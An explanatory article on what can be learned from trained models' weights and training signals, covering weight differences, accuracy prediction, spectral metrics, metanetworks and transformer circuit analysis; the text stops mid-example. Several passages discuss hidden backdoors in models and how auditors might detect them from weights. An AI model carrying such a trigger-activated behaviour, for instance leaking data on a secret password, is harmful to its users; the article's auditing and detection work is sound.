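# What can be learned from the weights and training signals of trained AI models, and whether it makes them safer, more reliable and easier to interpret

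## What weights and training signals are, and what reading them could tell us

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. People write this program but don't choose the weights themselves. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

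Training a model leaves two kinds of record, the weights, which are stored in a file, and the training signals. The training signals are quantities produced during training: error measurements, rewards, the direction of each adjustment, and copies of the weights from intermediate moments. For several years researchers have tried to use both to learn whether a model performs well, what a later round of training changed in it, whether someone planted a hidden behaviour, and which data a behaviour came from.

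The usual way to learn about a model is to run it and observe what it does. This works well, and other methods should be judged against it. But running a model only samples its behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 possible prompts that are just ten tokens long, and no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The weights are a single finite file that determines how the model responds to all of them.

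### The basic terms, in a network with four weights

Most weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and the entry in row i and column j sets how much of input j goes into output i. A real language model chains hundreds of large matrices with other operations in between, but an example with four weights is enough to explain the vocabulary.

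```
base W:    1    0      fine-tuned W:    1    0      difference ΔW:    0    0
           0    1                       0.6  1                        0.6  0
```

The base matrix copies its input, so (3, 5) comes out as (3, 5). Activations are values like these, which the network computes as it processes an input. They change from input to input, while the weights stay the same.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base model, on new data. Suppose the new data is a single example, with input (1, 0) and correct output (1, 0.6). The loss is a single number for how wrong the model is, here the squared error. The base model outputs (1, 0), so its loss is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. It is −1.2 for the bottom-left weight, so raising that weight lowers the loss. It is zero for the other three weights, because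 the first output is already right and the bottom-right weight multiplies an input of zero.

Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiple of 0.25, the bottom-left weight goes from 0 to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, approaching 0.6. Over the first two steps, the loss falls from 0.36 to 0.09 to 0.0225. A checkpoint is a copy of the matrix from any one of these points in training.

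Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the weight difference, ΔW. The standard tool for taking such a matrix apart is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the amount of the input that lies along one direction (v), multiplies it by a strength (σ, the singular value), and adds the result to the output along another direction (u). The pieces are ordered by strength. The example has only one piece, with v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and σ = 0.6, so all the fine-tuning did was add 0.6 times the first input to the second output.

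A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a fine-tune made of a few such pieces from the start. The developer freezes the base matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is ΔW. In the 2×2 example, they would be the column (0, 1) and the row (0.6, 0), which together hold as many numbers as the full matrix. For larger matrices, the adapter is much smaller. A 4,096×4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter for it with 16 pieces holds 131,072, less than a hundredth as many. Adapters are convenient for studying fine-tuning because the change comes in its own file.

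### Why having the weights is different from reading them

The weights and the architecture (the fixed sequence of operations) together determine the model's output for every possible input. In a language model, that output is a probability for each possible next token. Random sampling and the surrounding software come afterwards and are not part of this function. Someone can have the complete weights file and still have no idea what the model does.

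In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compared this to having a compiled program without its source code. The weights correspond to the program's binary instructions, the architecture to the machine that runs them, and the activations to the contents of memory. The comparison gives some grounds for hope, because engineers do reverse-engineer large programs without trying every input. But they can't interpret an instruction that adds one memory cell to another until they know what the cells hold, and likewise a person can't interpret a weight without understanding the activations on either side of it. The 0.6 in the example might link "the user mentions a bank" to "be more polite", or a secret password to "leak the customer's data", and the matrix would be the same in both cases.

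Two files with very different weights can also compute the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main cases. The simplest is reordering. If two neurons in a hidden layer are swapped, along with the matching connections in the next layer, every output stays the same. A layer of 100 neurons has around 10^158 such orderings. Comparing two independently trained models weight by weight is therefore close to useless, but subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tune usually makes sense, because both start from the same ordering.

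Another difficulty is following the computation that the weights perform. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read the raw weights of toy transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with about 2,000 weights each. The model learned to multiply weights by a vector, but when it had to compute a whole block of the network at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%, which it could have reached by ignoring the block's weights. When ordinary code chained the steps together instead, the model predicted the outputs of unfamiliar toy transformers with 99% accuracy. The paper concludes that the bottleneck was composing the operations, not access to the weights. That seems right, although the combined system is then close to a slow way of running the network.

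### What the model will do, how it came to do it, and when it will fail

People study weights and training signals to answer different questions, and a method that works well for one can be useless for the others.

The question most closely tied to safety is what a model will do. A model may behave well in every test and badly on some input nobody tried. The four-weight example is a harmless case of this. The base and fine-tuned matrices give the same answer on the input (0, 1), so a tester who tried only inputs starting with zero would conclude that the fine-tuning had done nothing, even though ΔW shows a change. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone can audit a model for hidden backdoors through outside testing alone. Much of the interest in weights comes from people who doubt that this is possible.

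We often can't determine from a model's final weights how it came to do something. Suppose the fine-tuning example had been (0.5, 0) with the right answer (0.5, 0.3). Training would have converged on the same matrix, only more slowly. To tell the two histories apart, you need the data, or at least the losses. *Position* (2026), which argues for a science of training dynamics, treats a finished model as one snapshot of a process and argues that the process is what we should explain. Its case is partly practical. It cites earlier work in which a model's intermediate checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the model would end up memorising. A developer who can predict that a model will memorise sensitive text can change the data before that happens. Interpretability, the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, covers both how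 a model came to do something and how its finished computation works.

The completeness of the file helps less than you'd expect in judging reliability, because a model fails when the function it computes doesn't match the world. The fine-tuned matrix is perfect if the right answer really does include 0.6 of the first input, and wrong on nearly everything if it doesn't. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) states that weights determine accuracy only once you fix the distribution of data that the network will face. The paper's predictor takes only weights as input, but it was fitted to thousands of other networks trained on the same images, so it contains indirect information about that data. Any method for predicting failures from weights needs information about the world, and it is worth checking where that information comes from.

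### What an examiner gets to see

How much an examiner can learn depends largely on what the developer shares. An examiner with only the final weights can learn the least. Applying the SVD to the fine-tuned matrix alone gives two pieces, of strength 1.34 and 0.74, each mixing both inputs, and without the base model the examiner cannot tell that the 0.6 is new. Subtracting the base model's weights isolates the change. If the developer also shares the training logs, checkpoints and data, the examiner can, at least in principle, answer questions about the model's history.

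*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send queries and read replies, from white-box access to weights, activations and gradients. It separates both from "outside-the-box" access to things like code, documentation and training data. White-box access does not normally include the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. That paper also suggests ranking types of access by how close they bring the auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving cost aside.

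Some open models have a very good public record of their training. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia language models for this kind of study, with 154 checkpoints per model. The checkpoints are closer together early in training, then come every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. However, *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that one checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter model is wrong at the source, and excludes the measurements that depend on it.

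By contrast, outside evaluators of the leading commercial models rarely if ever receive training data or model internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes several levels of access, the highest of which includes full activations and gradients, and notes that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model. Concern about the most powerful models motivates much of this research, but outsiders mostly have to do it on other models, a mismatch that Orgad and colleagues also raise.

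### Four grades of success

Claims to have "read" a model's weights vary enormously in strength, and it helps to have a scale for them.

The weakest result is to predict a property of a network, such as its accuracy. The prediction may be very good, but it doesn't explain why the network has that property. A stronger result is to flag an anomaly in the model. In the 2×2 case, that would mean noticing an unusual entry in the corner without knowing what it does. Kabra and colleagues achieved this second kind of result with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input pattern switches on. They say their detector picks up statistical correlates of a backdoor rather than its mechanism.

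Naming the behaviour is harder, because it means stating what the model does and on which inputs, such as "the second output now rises by 0.6 for every unit of the first input". This is the first grade at which a developer would know what to look for in the model's replies. Showing the cause goes further still and requires an intervention. In this example, the developer would set the 0.6 back to zero, run the matrix again, and check that the behaviour has gone and nothing else has changed. This is trivial with four weights but rare in a model with billions, because a behaviour may depend on many weights that also affect other behaviours.

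A result at any grade also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability work to beat standard alternatives, such as prompting and fine-tuning, before it counts as a practical success. For weights, the alternative can be as simple as a one-line statistic. In the experiments of *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026), language models reading trained weights found nothing that such a statistic of the same weights had missed.

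### From two papers in 2020 to "artifacts"

Researchers had been looking inside neural networks for decades, though mostly at activations. Barez and colleagues describe a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019. In probing, a small classifier tries to extract a fact, such as the length of a sentence, from a layer's activations. Treating the weights of thousands of trained networks as data took off in 2020, with two papers that went in different directions.

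Unterthiner and colleagues at Google predicted the accuracy of small image classifiers from simple statistics of their weights. For *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 networks under randomly chosen conditions, saved each one at 20 points during training, and taught other networks to identify from the weights which dataset, optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) or starting values had been used. A short run of consecutive weights often revealed a good deal about the set-up, which they flagged as a privacy problem as well as a scientific result. The networks examined in both studies were tiny, with 4,970 weights each in Google's and roughly 390,000 in the largest of the others.

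Later work built networks that account for reordered neurons when reading weights, and others that generate new weights. By 2025 public repositories held more than a million models, and the field had a workshop, *Neural Network Weights as a New Data Modality*, at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. The workshop's *Call for Papers* covered using weights to infer a model's properties and behaviour, trace its lineage, interpret it and find backdoors in it. *Weight Space Learning*, an invited talk at ICML in 2026, described the field as moving from small, purpose-built collections of networks to the models on public hubs.

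The next workshop is NeurIPS's *Neural Network Artifacts as a New Data Modality* (2026), scheduled for 13 December in Paris. Two of its organisers, Giorgos Bouritsas and Bo Zhao, also helped to organise the ICLR workshop. The title is nearly the same, but "artifacts" has replaced "weights", a change broad enough to include checkpoints, gradients and other by-products of training. A separate workshop on data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, is in its third edition and meets in Sydney.

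## Predicting a model's quality and properties from its weights

Accuracy is the simplest property to predict from a model's weights. It is a single number, anyone with test data can check the prediction, and researchers can build a training set for the predictor by training thousands of small networks and measuring their accuracy. They have tried predicting accuracy from summary statistics of each layer, from the spectra of the weight matrices, and with neural networks that take other networks' weights as input.

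### Means, variances and percentiles

In 2020 Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 30,000 image classifiers on each of four small datasets. Every network had the same four layers, but the hyperparameters (choices such as the optimiser, the learning rate and the spread of the starting values) varied at random. For each layer they computed seven statistics of the connection weights: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles. They computed the same seven for the biases, the constants a layer adds to its outputs, which made 56 numbers per network. For each dataset, they trained a regression method built from decision trees on 15,000 of the networks to predict accuracy from these numbers, then tested it on the rest.

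The predictions were very good, with an R² between 0.984 and 0.993, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. The same method scored slightly lower on the raw weights, 0.970 to 0.989, even though they contain all the information in the 56 statistics. Unterthiner and colleagues suspect that percentiles help because computing them means sorting the weights, which the regression can't easily learn to do.

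Part of the score comes from the mix of networks in the collection. On three of the four datasets, the most common accuracy was around 10%, which is what a network gets by guessing among ten classes. Telling a failed network from a working one is much easier than ranking two good ones, and doing it correctly raises R² a lot. Among the networks trained with two of the optimisers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the largest final-layer bias was enough to identify the failures, because it was below 0.1 in all of them and above 0.1 in every other network.

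The 56 statistics also ignore the order of the weights. Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer would leave the predicted accuracy unchanged, but the network's actual accuracy would almost certainly drop to chance. The predictor works because training doesn't produce shuffled networks, but it contains no information about what any particular network computes.

Unterthiner and colleagues tested how well such a predictor works outside its own collection. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and is 1 if they agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. A predictor fitted to networks from one dataset scored 0.85 to 0.93 on networks from that dataset and 0.60 to 0.80 on networks from the others. A score of 0.60 means that it put about 80% of pairs in the right order.

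The predictor transferred less well to another architecture. On 216 larger image classifiers of the ResNet32 type, tau was 0.28, 0.59 or 0.32, depending on the width of the network. Ranking those models by their training accuracy gave 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64. The predictions also matched training accuracy slightly better than test accuracy. This is a weakness because overfitting shows up as a gap between the two. The small networks in the collection hardly overfitted, so the predictor had almost no examples of overfitting to learn from.

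Eilertsen and colleagues tried to recover training choices from a model's weights. A simple linear classifier that used statistics of each layer could identify the dataset, optimiser and activation function almost as well as a deep network could. Only the batch size, the number of examples per training step, was hard to recover. The evidence was often concentrated in particular parts of the model. For example, most of the evidence about the optimiser was in the biases of the convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters.

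Weights carry traces of the hyperparameters used in training, so a predictor could estimate accuracy well largely by identifying the training recipe and associating it with the accuracy it usually produces. Unterthiner and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.92 to 0.94 when predicting accuracy from hyperparameters alone. Reliance on the recipe would also explain why predictors' scores fall when the recipe changes.

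### How WeightWatcher fits a power law

Another approach needs no collection of example networks. It uses random matrix theory, the study of how the eigenvalues of large random matrices behave. Martin and Mahoney (2021) explain in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* how their open-source tool, WeightWatcher, applies this theory.

For a layer with an N×M weight matrix W, the tool computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. These are the squared singular values of W divided by N, so a large one marks a direction in which the layer strongly amplifies its input. The eigenvalues of a random matrix fall within a band with sharp edges. In a trained network, some lie far above the band, and the upper part of their histogram often looks like a power law, with the number of eigenvalues near λ falling off as λ^(−α). When the exponent α (alpha) is small, the number falls slowly, leaving a "heavy tail" of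 very large eigenvalues.

To find alpha, the tool picks a starting point for the tail, λ_min, and fits the n eigenvalues above it. The standard estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ_min)

The tool repeats this for different starting points and keeps the one where the fitted curve lies closest to the data. For example, a tail with eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives an alpha of about 2.0, and a more tightly packed tail of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 gives about 4.1, though real tails have many more eigenvalues. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 changes neither result, because alpha measures the shape of the spectrum, not its scale.

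According to heavy-tailed self-regularisation, the theory behind the tool, a moderately heavy tail means that a layer has learned real correlations in its data. An alpha below 2 is supposed to indicate overfitting, and a high alpha a layer that has learned little. Papers disagree on the healthy range, however. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) gives it as 2 to 6. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) sets a hard lower limit of 2 and a loose upper limit of 5 to 6, while *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes anything above 4 as under-trained and nearly random. A layer with an alpha of 5 would therefore be healthy by the Bielik report's range but under-trained by the privacy paper's.

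WeightWatcher can score a whole model by averaging alpha over the layers or by computing AlphaHat, which multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. Martin and Mahoney reported in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) that AlphaHat outperformed metrics from statistical learning theory on hundreds of published vision and language models. The Bielik team ran WeightWatcher on checkpoints from one fine-tuning stage of their 11-billion-parameter language model, and used the alphas to help adjust training and choose between models.

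### What else changes alpha

Alpha might reflect a network's architecture or training settings instead of its quality. Martin and Mahoney found a clear case of this in about 150 image classifiers from a public contest on predicting how well models generalise (how well they do on data they weren't trained on). Among networks of the same depth, alpha fell as accuracy rose, as the theory predicts. But in one of the contest's two tasks, the trend reversed when they pooled networks of different depths, an example of Simpson's paradox. The same kind of reversal occurred in that task for the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which measures scale. So comparing the alphas of a shallow model and a deep one can rank the worse model higher.

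The shape of a weight matrix also affects its eigenvalues, even before training. If the entries of a random matrix have variance σ², its eigenvalues fall between σ²(1 − √γ)² and σ²(1 + √γ)², where γ is the short side divided by the long side. This range is 0 to 4σ² for a square matrix, but only 0.47σ² to 1.73σ² for a matrix ten times as long as it is wide. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, found that these differences bias estimates of the tail enough to produce wrong diagnoses. They corrected for this by analysing submatrices of one fixed aspect ratio taken from every layer. The correction improved several applications, including choosing how much to remove from each layer when shrinking a language model.

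In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026), an independent researcher, tested what alpha responds to by training small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with between 0% and 100% of the training labels replaced by random ones. The alpha of one middle layer predicted accuracy on clean test data with an R² of 0.984, compared with 0.149 for the best conventional measure, which was based on the overall size of one layer's weights.

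Loftus argues persuasively that a network needs only a few strong directions to separate ten classes of digit. Shuffled labels have no pattern, so the network has to memorise the examples one by one, which spreads the changes over many directions. In the first layer, 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay above the random band after training on real labels, compared with 76% after training on shuffled labels.

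Alpha did much worse when Loftus kept the labels clean and varied the hyperparameters. Across 180 configurations, its R² was 0.167, compared with 0.219 for a simple measure of the total size of the weights. The networks were all between 91.1% and 98.6% accurate, so there was less variation to predict. The configurations also differed in depth, so the problem that Martin and Mahoney found may have contributed to the weak result.

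Loftus's figures cast doubt on the healthy range too. After training on fully shuffled labels, the network had a test accuracy of 9.9%, yet its first layer had an alpha of 3.5, which is healthy by all three descriptions of the range. The comparison is rough, because Loftus always fits the top tenth of the eigenvalues, while WeightWatcher chooses where the tail begins. Alpha was still useful here for comparing networks that differed only in their labels, but a fixed cut-off would have missed the worst of them.

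### Networks with the same behaviour and different alphas

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) make a more fundamental objection in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. Two networks that compute the same function are equally good, so any valid measure of quality should give them roughly the same score.

Measures of scale fail this test because they can change while the network's output stays the same. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. In a two-layer ReLU network, you can multiply the first matrix by any positive number b and divide the second by b without changing the output. The first layer's eigenvalues are then multiplied by b², so a measure that depends on their size can take almost any value. The same problem affects versions of alpha that include the largest eigenvalue.

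This rescaling doesn't change alpha, so Mason-Williams and colleagues changed whole layers instead. They trained 100 networks on MNIST, to an average accuracy of 96.8%, and then reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. Resetting any one of three middle layers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but often left alpha well outside the range of 2 to 6. When they filled a layer with new random values instead, accuracy fell to about chance because the other layers had adapted to the layer's original values, but the alphas looked much the same as after a reset.

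They repeated the random replacement on four larger models: two image classifiers, GPT-2 and the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large. The rank correlation between a layer's alpha and the model's performance was close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.01. They also trained MNIST networks with alpha fixed in the range 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20. Performance was similar in all three groups, although fixing the spectrum made every network worse than normal training did.

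The experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues show that the quality of a whole model can't be inferred from one layer's alpha. A layer full of random numbers is untrained, so a high alpha describes that layer correctly. The researchers conclude more broadly that such metrics are unrelated to performance or training, but their experiments don't rule out a useful correlation among networks trained in the ordinary way. Mason-Williams and colleagues accept that these networks usually have average alphas between 2 and 6, and attribute this partly to standard starting values and partly to the usual training algorithm.

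Because of that correlation, a developer comparing checkpoints from a single run can reasonably treat an unusual alpha as a reason to investigate. Alpha is much weaker evidence for an auditor examining someone else's model, because the supplier could change it while barely changing what the model does.

### Attempts to explain the correlation

*SETOL* (2025), short for semi-empirical theory of learning, proposes a reason why the shape of a spectrum might be related to quality. It uses methods from statistical physics to derive a measure of a single layer's quality, and links this measure to alpha and AlphaHat. It models the layer as a student learning from a teacher, and takes the teacher from measurements of real trained networks. Because the theory starts from the trained layer, it is better at explaining why alpha might indicate quality than at predicting what training will produce.

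Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, take a statistical approach. Mahoney is one of them. They start from the marginal likelihood, a standard measure of how well a model's assumptions fit its data, and show that under certain conditions you can compute it, up to a constant, from the final layer's weights alone. For m eigenvalues λᵢ of WᵀW and a regularisation strength c, the score is

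F = (c/2m) Σ λᵢ − (1/2m) Σ ln λᵢ + ½ ln(2π/c)

A lower F is better. The first term penalises large weights and the second penalises eigenvalues close to zero. If you choose the c that minimises F, then F reduces to a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. That ratio is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so with this choice of c a heavy tail doesn't by itself improve F. When Wilson and colleagues hold c fixed, they find a best level of heaviness that depends on c and the shape of the matrix.

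Their tests include far larger models than the 2020 collections did. The rank correlation between F and accuracy was −0.71 for published image classifiers, −0.66 for Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and −0.77 for Qwen3.5 language models of up to 397 billion. But each language family included only six models, too few for either correlation to be significant at the usual 5% level, which would require a magnitude of about 0.89. Larger models in a family also tend to be better, so F should have to predict accuracy better than the number of parameters does, since anyone with the weights can count them.

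The correlations during training are much higher, at 0.986 for the one-billion-parameter Pythia and 0.965 for the largest. However, Wilson and colleagues set c using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, and they acknowledge having to tune it afterwards for image models. A developer with no test data couldn't do this. F also showed no correlation with accuracy for vision transformers (image models built like language models) or for models that apply dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the final layer. WeightWatcher's metrics did just as badly on both.

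### Why raw weights are hard to learn from

A spectrum discards most of the information in a matrix. A metanetwork, a neural network that takes another network's weights as input, could in principle use all of it. The main obstacle is that many different sets of weights compute the same function.

Predicting a model's properties from its raw weights is hard partly because reordering its hidden units changes the weight list but not the output. A layer of just ten hidden units has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and a metanetwork that takes the weights as a plain list has to learn to give the same prediction for all of them. ReLU units add to the problem because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. This works for any positive factor, so even with a fixed ordering, infinitely many sets of weights compute the same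 function.

Low-rank adapters have a symmetry of their own. If B and A are an adapter's two thin matrices, then for any invertible matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

In the four-weight example, the column (0, 1) times the row (0.6, 0) gives the same ΔW as the column (0, 3) times the row (0.2, 0). For an adapter with 16 pieces, G is a 16×16 matrix whose 256 entries can vary without affecting the model. Two adapters that make the same change can therefore be stored as completely different numbers.

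### Metanetworks

*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes how researchers have dealt with reordering. The simplest method is data augmentation, where the metanetwork trains on many reordered copies of each network, all with the same label. This works with any design but takes a lot of computation.

Navon, Zhou and their respective colleagues instead built the symmetry into the metanetwork by designing equivariant layers. Reordering the input network's units reorders such a layer's outputs in the same way and has no other effect. Adding up the outputs then gives a result that doesn't depend on the order. Take a network with two hidden units, one with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, the other with weights of 2 and 5. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 3 + 10 = 13, whichever unit comes first. Rescaling the first unit's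 weights to 10 and 0.3 still gives 13. A metanetwork replaces the multiplication with a learned function. Atkinson notes that these designs are efficient but need careful adaptation to each new architecture.

Graph-based designs avoid much of that work. They represent each neuron as a point in a graph and each weight as a connection between two points. The points have no order, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter, and graphs can describe networks of many shapes. Han and colleagues credit Kofinas and Lim, among others, with designs of this kind. But these metanetworks are slow and use a lot of memory, according to Atkinson.

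For adapters, the natural solution is to work with the product BA, which is the same for every choice of G. The full product can be very large, but a program can compute its singular values and directions from the two thin matrices without writing it out. A small ambiguity remains because flipping the signs of both directions paired with a singular value leaves the product unchanged.

To test a metanetwork, Atkinson made 60,000 versions of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 1.2 million weights. For each version, he reset the last 400,000 weights and retrained them so that the network recognised just one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The metanetwork, which had 400 million parameters, then predicted each network's category from the retrained weights alone. At first, the correct category was among its top ten predictions 47% of the time. After Atkinson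 added up to 400 reordered copies of each network, its top prediction was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

This is more impressive than predicting accuracy, because the metanetwork predicts what the network does. But it transferred poorly to networks that recognised two categories. Its top two guesses included at least one of the categories 28.8% of the time and both only 1.4% of the time. Atkinson also scrambled the neurons without moving their connections to match, which destroys a network's behaviour but preserves many simple statistics of its weights. The metanetwork's accuracy dropped but stayed far above chance, so it had been using both how the weights fit together and statistics that have nothing to do with what the network computes.

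Another approach is to learn a general-purpose summary of the weights. An encoder compresses a network into a short list of numbers, a decoder tries to rebuild the weights from it, and a small predictor estimates accuracy or other properties from the list. Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeightCLIP* that training for reconstruction doesn't guarantee similar summaries for networks with similar training data. They therefore trained a second encoder on datasets and pushed each network's summary towards that of its own data. This grouped networks more clearly by training data and made the summaries more useful, but it required knowing every network's dataset while training the encoders.

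Model size is still the biggest limitation. Atkinson wrote in 2024 that every paper so far had used a medium-sized model to examine a small or tiny one, and his own metanetwork was more than 300 times larger than the models it examined. In 2026, Han and colleagues listed scaling to large models among the open questions, and the invited speaker at ICML named scalable designs as a challenge. Wilson and colleagues reported a result at 397 billion parameters, but their score uses only the spectrum of one matrix.

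### When running the model is the better option

If you have labelled test data, measuring a model's accuracy directly is almost always better than predicting it from the weights. With 1,000 test examples, the measured accuracy will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of the true figure, whatever the model's architecture or training recipe. Unterthiner and colleagues say that holding back some data would probably be a very strong baseline, and that their real aim was to understand training. They also had to train 15,000 networks to fit each predictor, which could only be worthwhile for someone with an enormous number of similar models to screen.

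Spectral methods need no such set-up, but they still take some computation. Finding the eigenvalues of a 4,096×4,096 matrix takes roughly as much arithmetic as passing 7,000 tokens through it, so analysing every layer of a language model takes about as much computation as running the model on a few thousand words. A full benchmark takes more, but a short test using the same amount of computation would measure performance directly. For very large models, spectral methods need less memory because they can load one matrix at a time, while running a model with 397 billion parameters takes hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory.

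The case for using weights is stronger when good test data don't exist, such as when a dataset's labels are unreliable and the test labels may contain the same mistakes as the training labels. Loftus calibrated a detector on networks with known amounts of label noise and applied it to a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors. It detected noise of 9%, with an error of 3%. Wilson and colleagues give the example of models whose developers keep the training data secret, but secrecy alone isn't much of an obstacle, since anyone can write new test questions.

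Test data are also missing when nobody knows which input to try, and Atkinson suggests that weights could help in that case. But a metanetwork needs labelled examples, and people can only label behaviours they already know about. Researchers who build backdoor classifiers get their labels by planting the backdoors themselves, so they must assume that real ones leave similar traces.

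## Reading a network's computation directly from its matrices

Researchers can work out what a single model computes by analysing its matrices, without training a metanetwork on thousands of labelled examples. This is one of the aims of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers can analyse some parts of a transformer with little more than matrix multiplication, but for most of it they have had to use data as well or change how they build the model.

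### Which tokens a head attends to, and what it copies

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for every token in the text. Each list starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a matrix E. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. After the last layer, another matrix, U, converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

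An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with a query, key, value and output matrix (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matrices only act in pairs. If x is the stream at the current token and y is the stream at an earlier one, then

attention score = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y

information copied = (W_O W_V)y

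The head turns its scores into proportions that add up to one, and copies from each token according to its proportion. The QK product therefore determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV product determines what it copies from them. The individual matrices mean much less, because W_Q and W_K can both change in ways that cancel out in their product, as can the two thin matrices of an adapter.

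In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, x and y are token embeddings. Multiplying the QK product by E on both sides gives a table of how strongly each token attends to every other token. Multiplying the OV product by E on one side and U on the other gives a table of how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but you can look up any pair of tokens without running the model.

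Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in such a model did a lot of copying, so that attending to a word made the model more likely to repeat it. The tables also revealed mistakes. For example, one head made "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". What a head copies depends only on the earlier token, here "keep", so the head also made "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, which are phrases a tester would probably never have tried.

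These models had at most two attention layers and no MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the weights outside the embeddings in a standard transformer. Many newer models also rotate the queries and keys according to each token's position, so they have a different QK product for each distance between tokens.

### Translating weights into tokens

You can also compare the weights of MLP neurons with tokens. A neuron's incoming weights determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Both sets of weights are as long as an embedding, so multiplying either by the embedding matrix gives a score for every token. If a neuron's outgoing weights score highest for "Paris", "French" and "Lyon", the neuron probably makes words about France more likely.

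Dar and colleagues extended this idea to all of a transformer's weights, including those in attention layers, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). Tokens also give models with the same vocabulary a shared set of coordinates. They used these coordinates to translate a fine-tuned classifier's weights into those of another model, which gave them a second classifier without further training. Other researchers have projected weight differences onto the vocabulary to look for backdoors.

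Projection works best near the input and output. The first layer reads token embeddings directly, and the last layer's output goes almost directly into U, so both can be described naturally in terms of tokens. A neuron in a middle layer reads a stream that earlier layers have altered, and later layers will alter the stream again after the neuron adds to it. The neuron may respond to a property such as being inside an open bracket, which doesn't correspond to any one token. Nonsensical top tokens are therefore only weak evidence that a middle-layer neuron does nothing useful.

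Multiplying together all the matrices between the neuron and the output is not a practical way to solve this. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and information can pass through any head in a layer or skip the layer. That makes 13^12, or about 23 trillion, routes through the attention layers alone. The MLPs are a bigger obstacle, because they apply a nonlinear function that no matrix product can represent.

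Dar and colleagues did much of their analysis on GPT-2 Medium, a public model from 2019 with about 350 million weights. People used it in practice, but it is tiny by current standards.

### More features than dimensions

Even with good coordinates, a large weight may not matter in practice. Models seem to represent features, such as "this text is in French", as directions in the stream. They can store more features than the stream has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

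A toy model published by Elhage and colleagues in 2022 makes this concrete. It has to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, using the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Training often arranges the five directions like the corners of a regular pentagon. If they all have length 1, turning on the first feature gives these scores before b and the ReLU:

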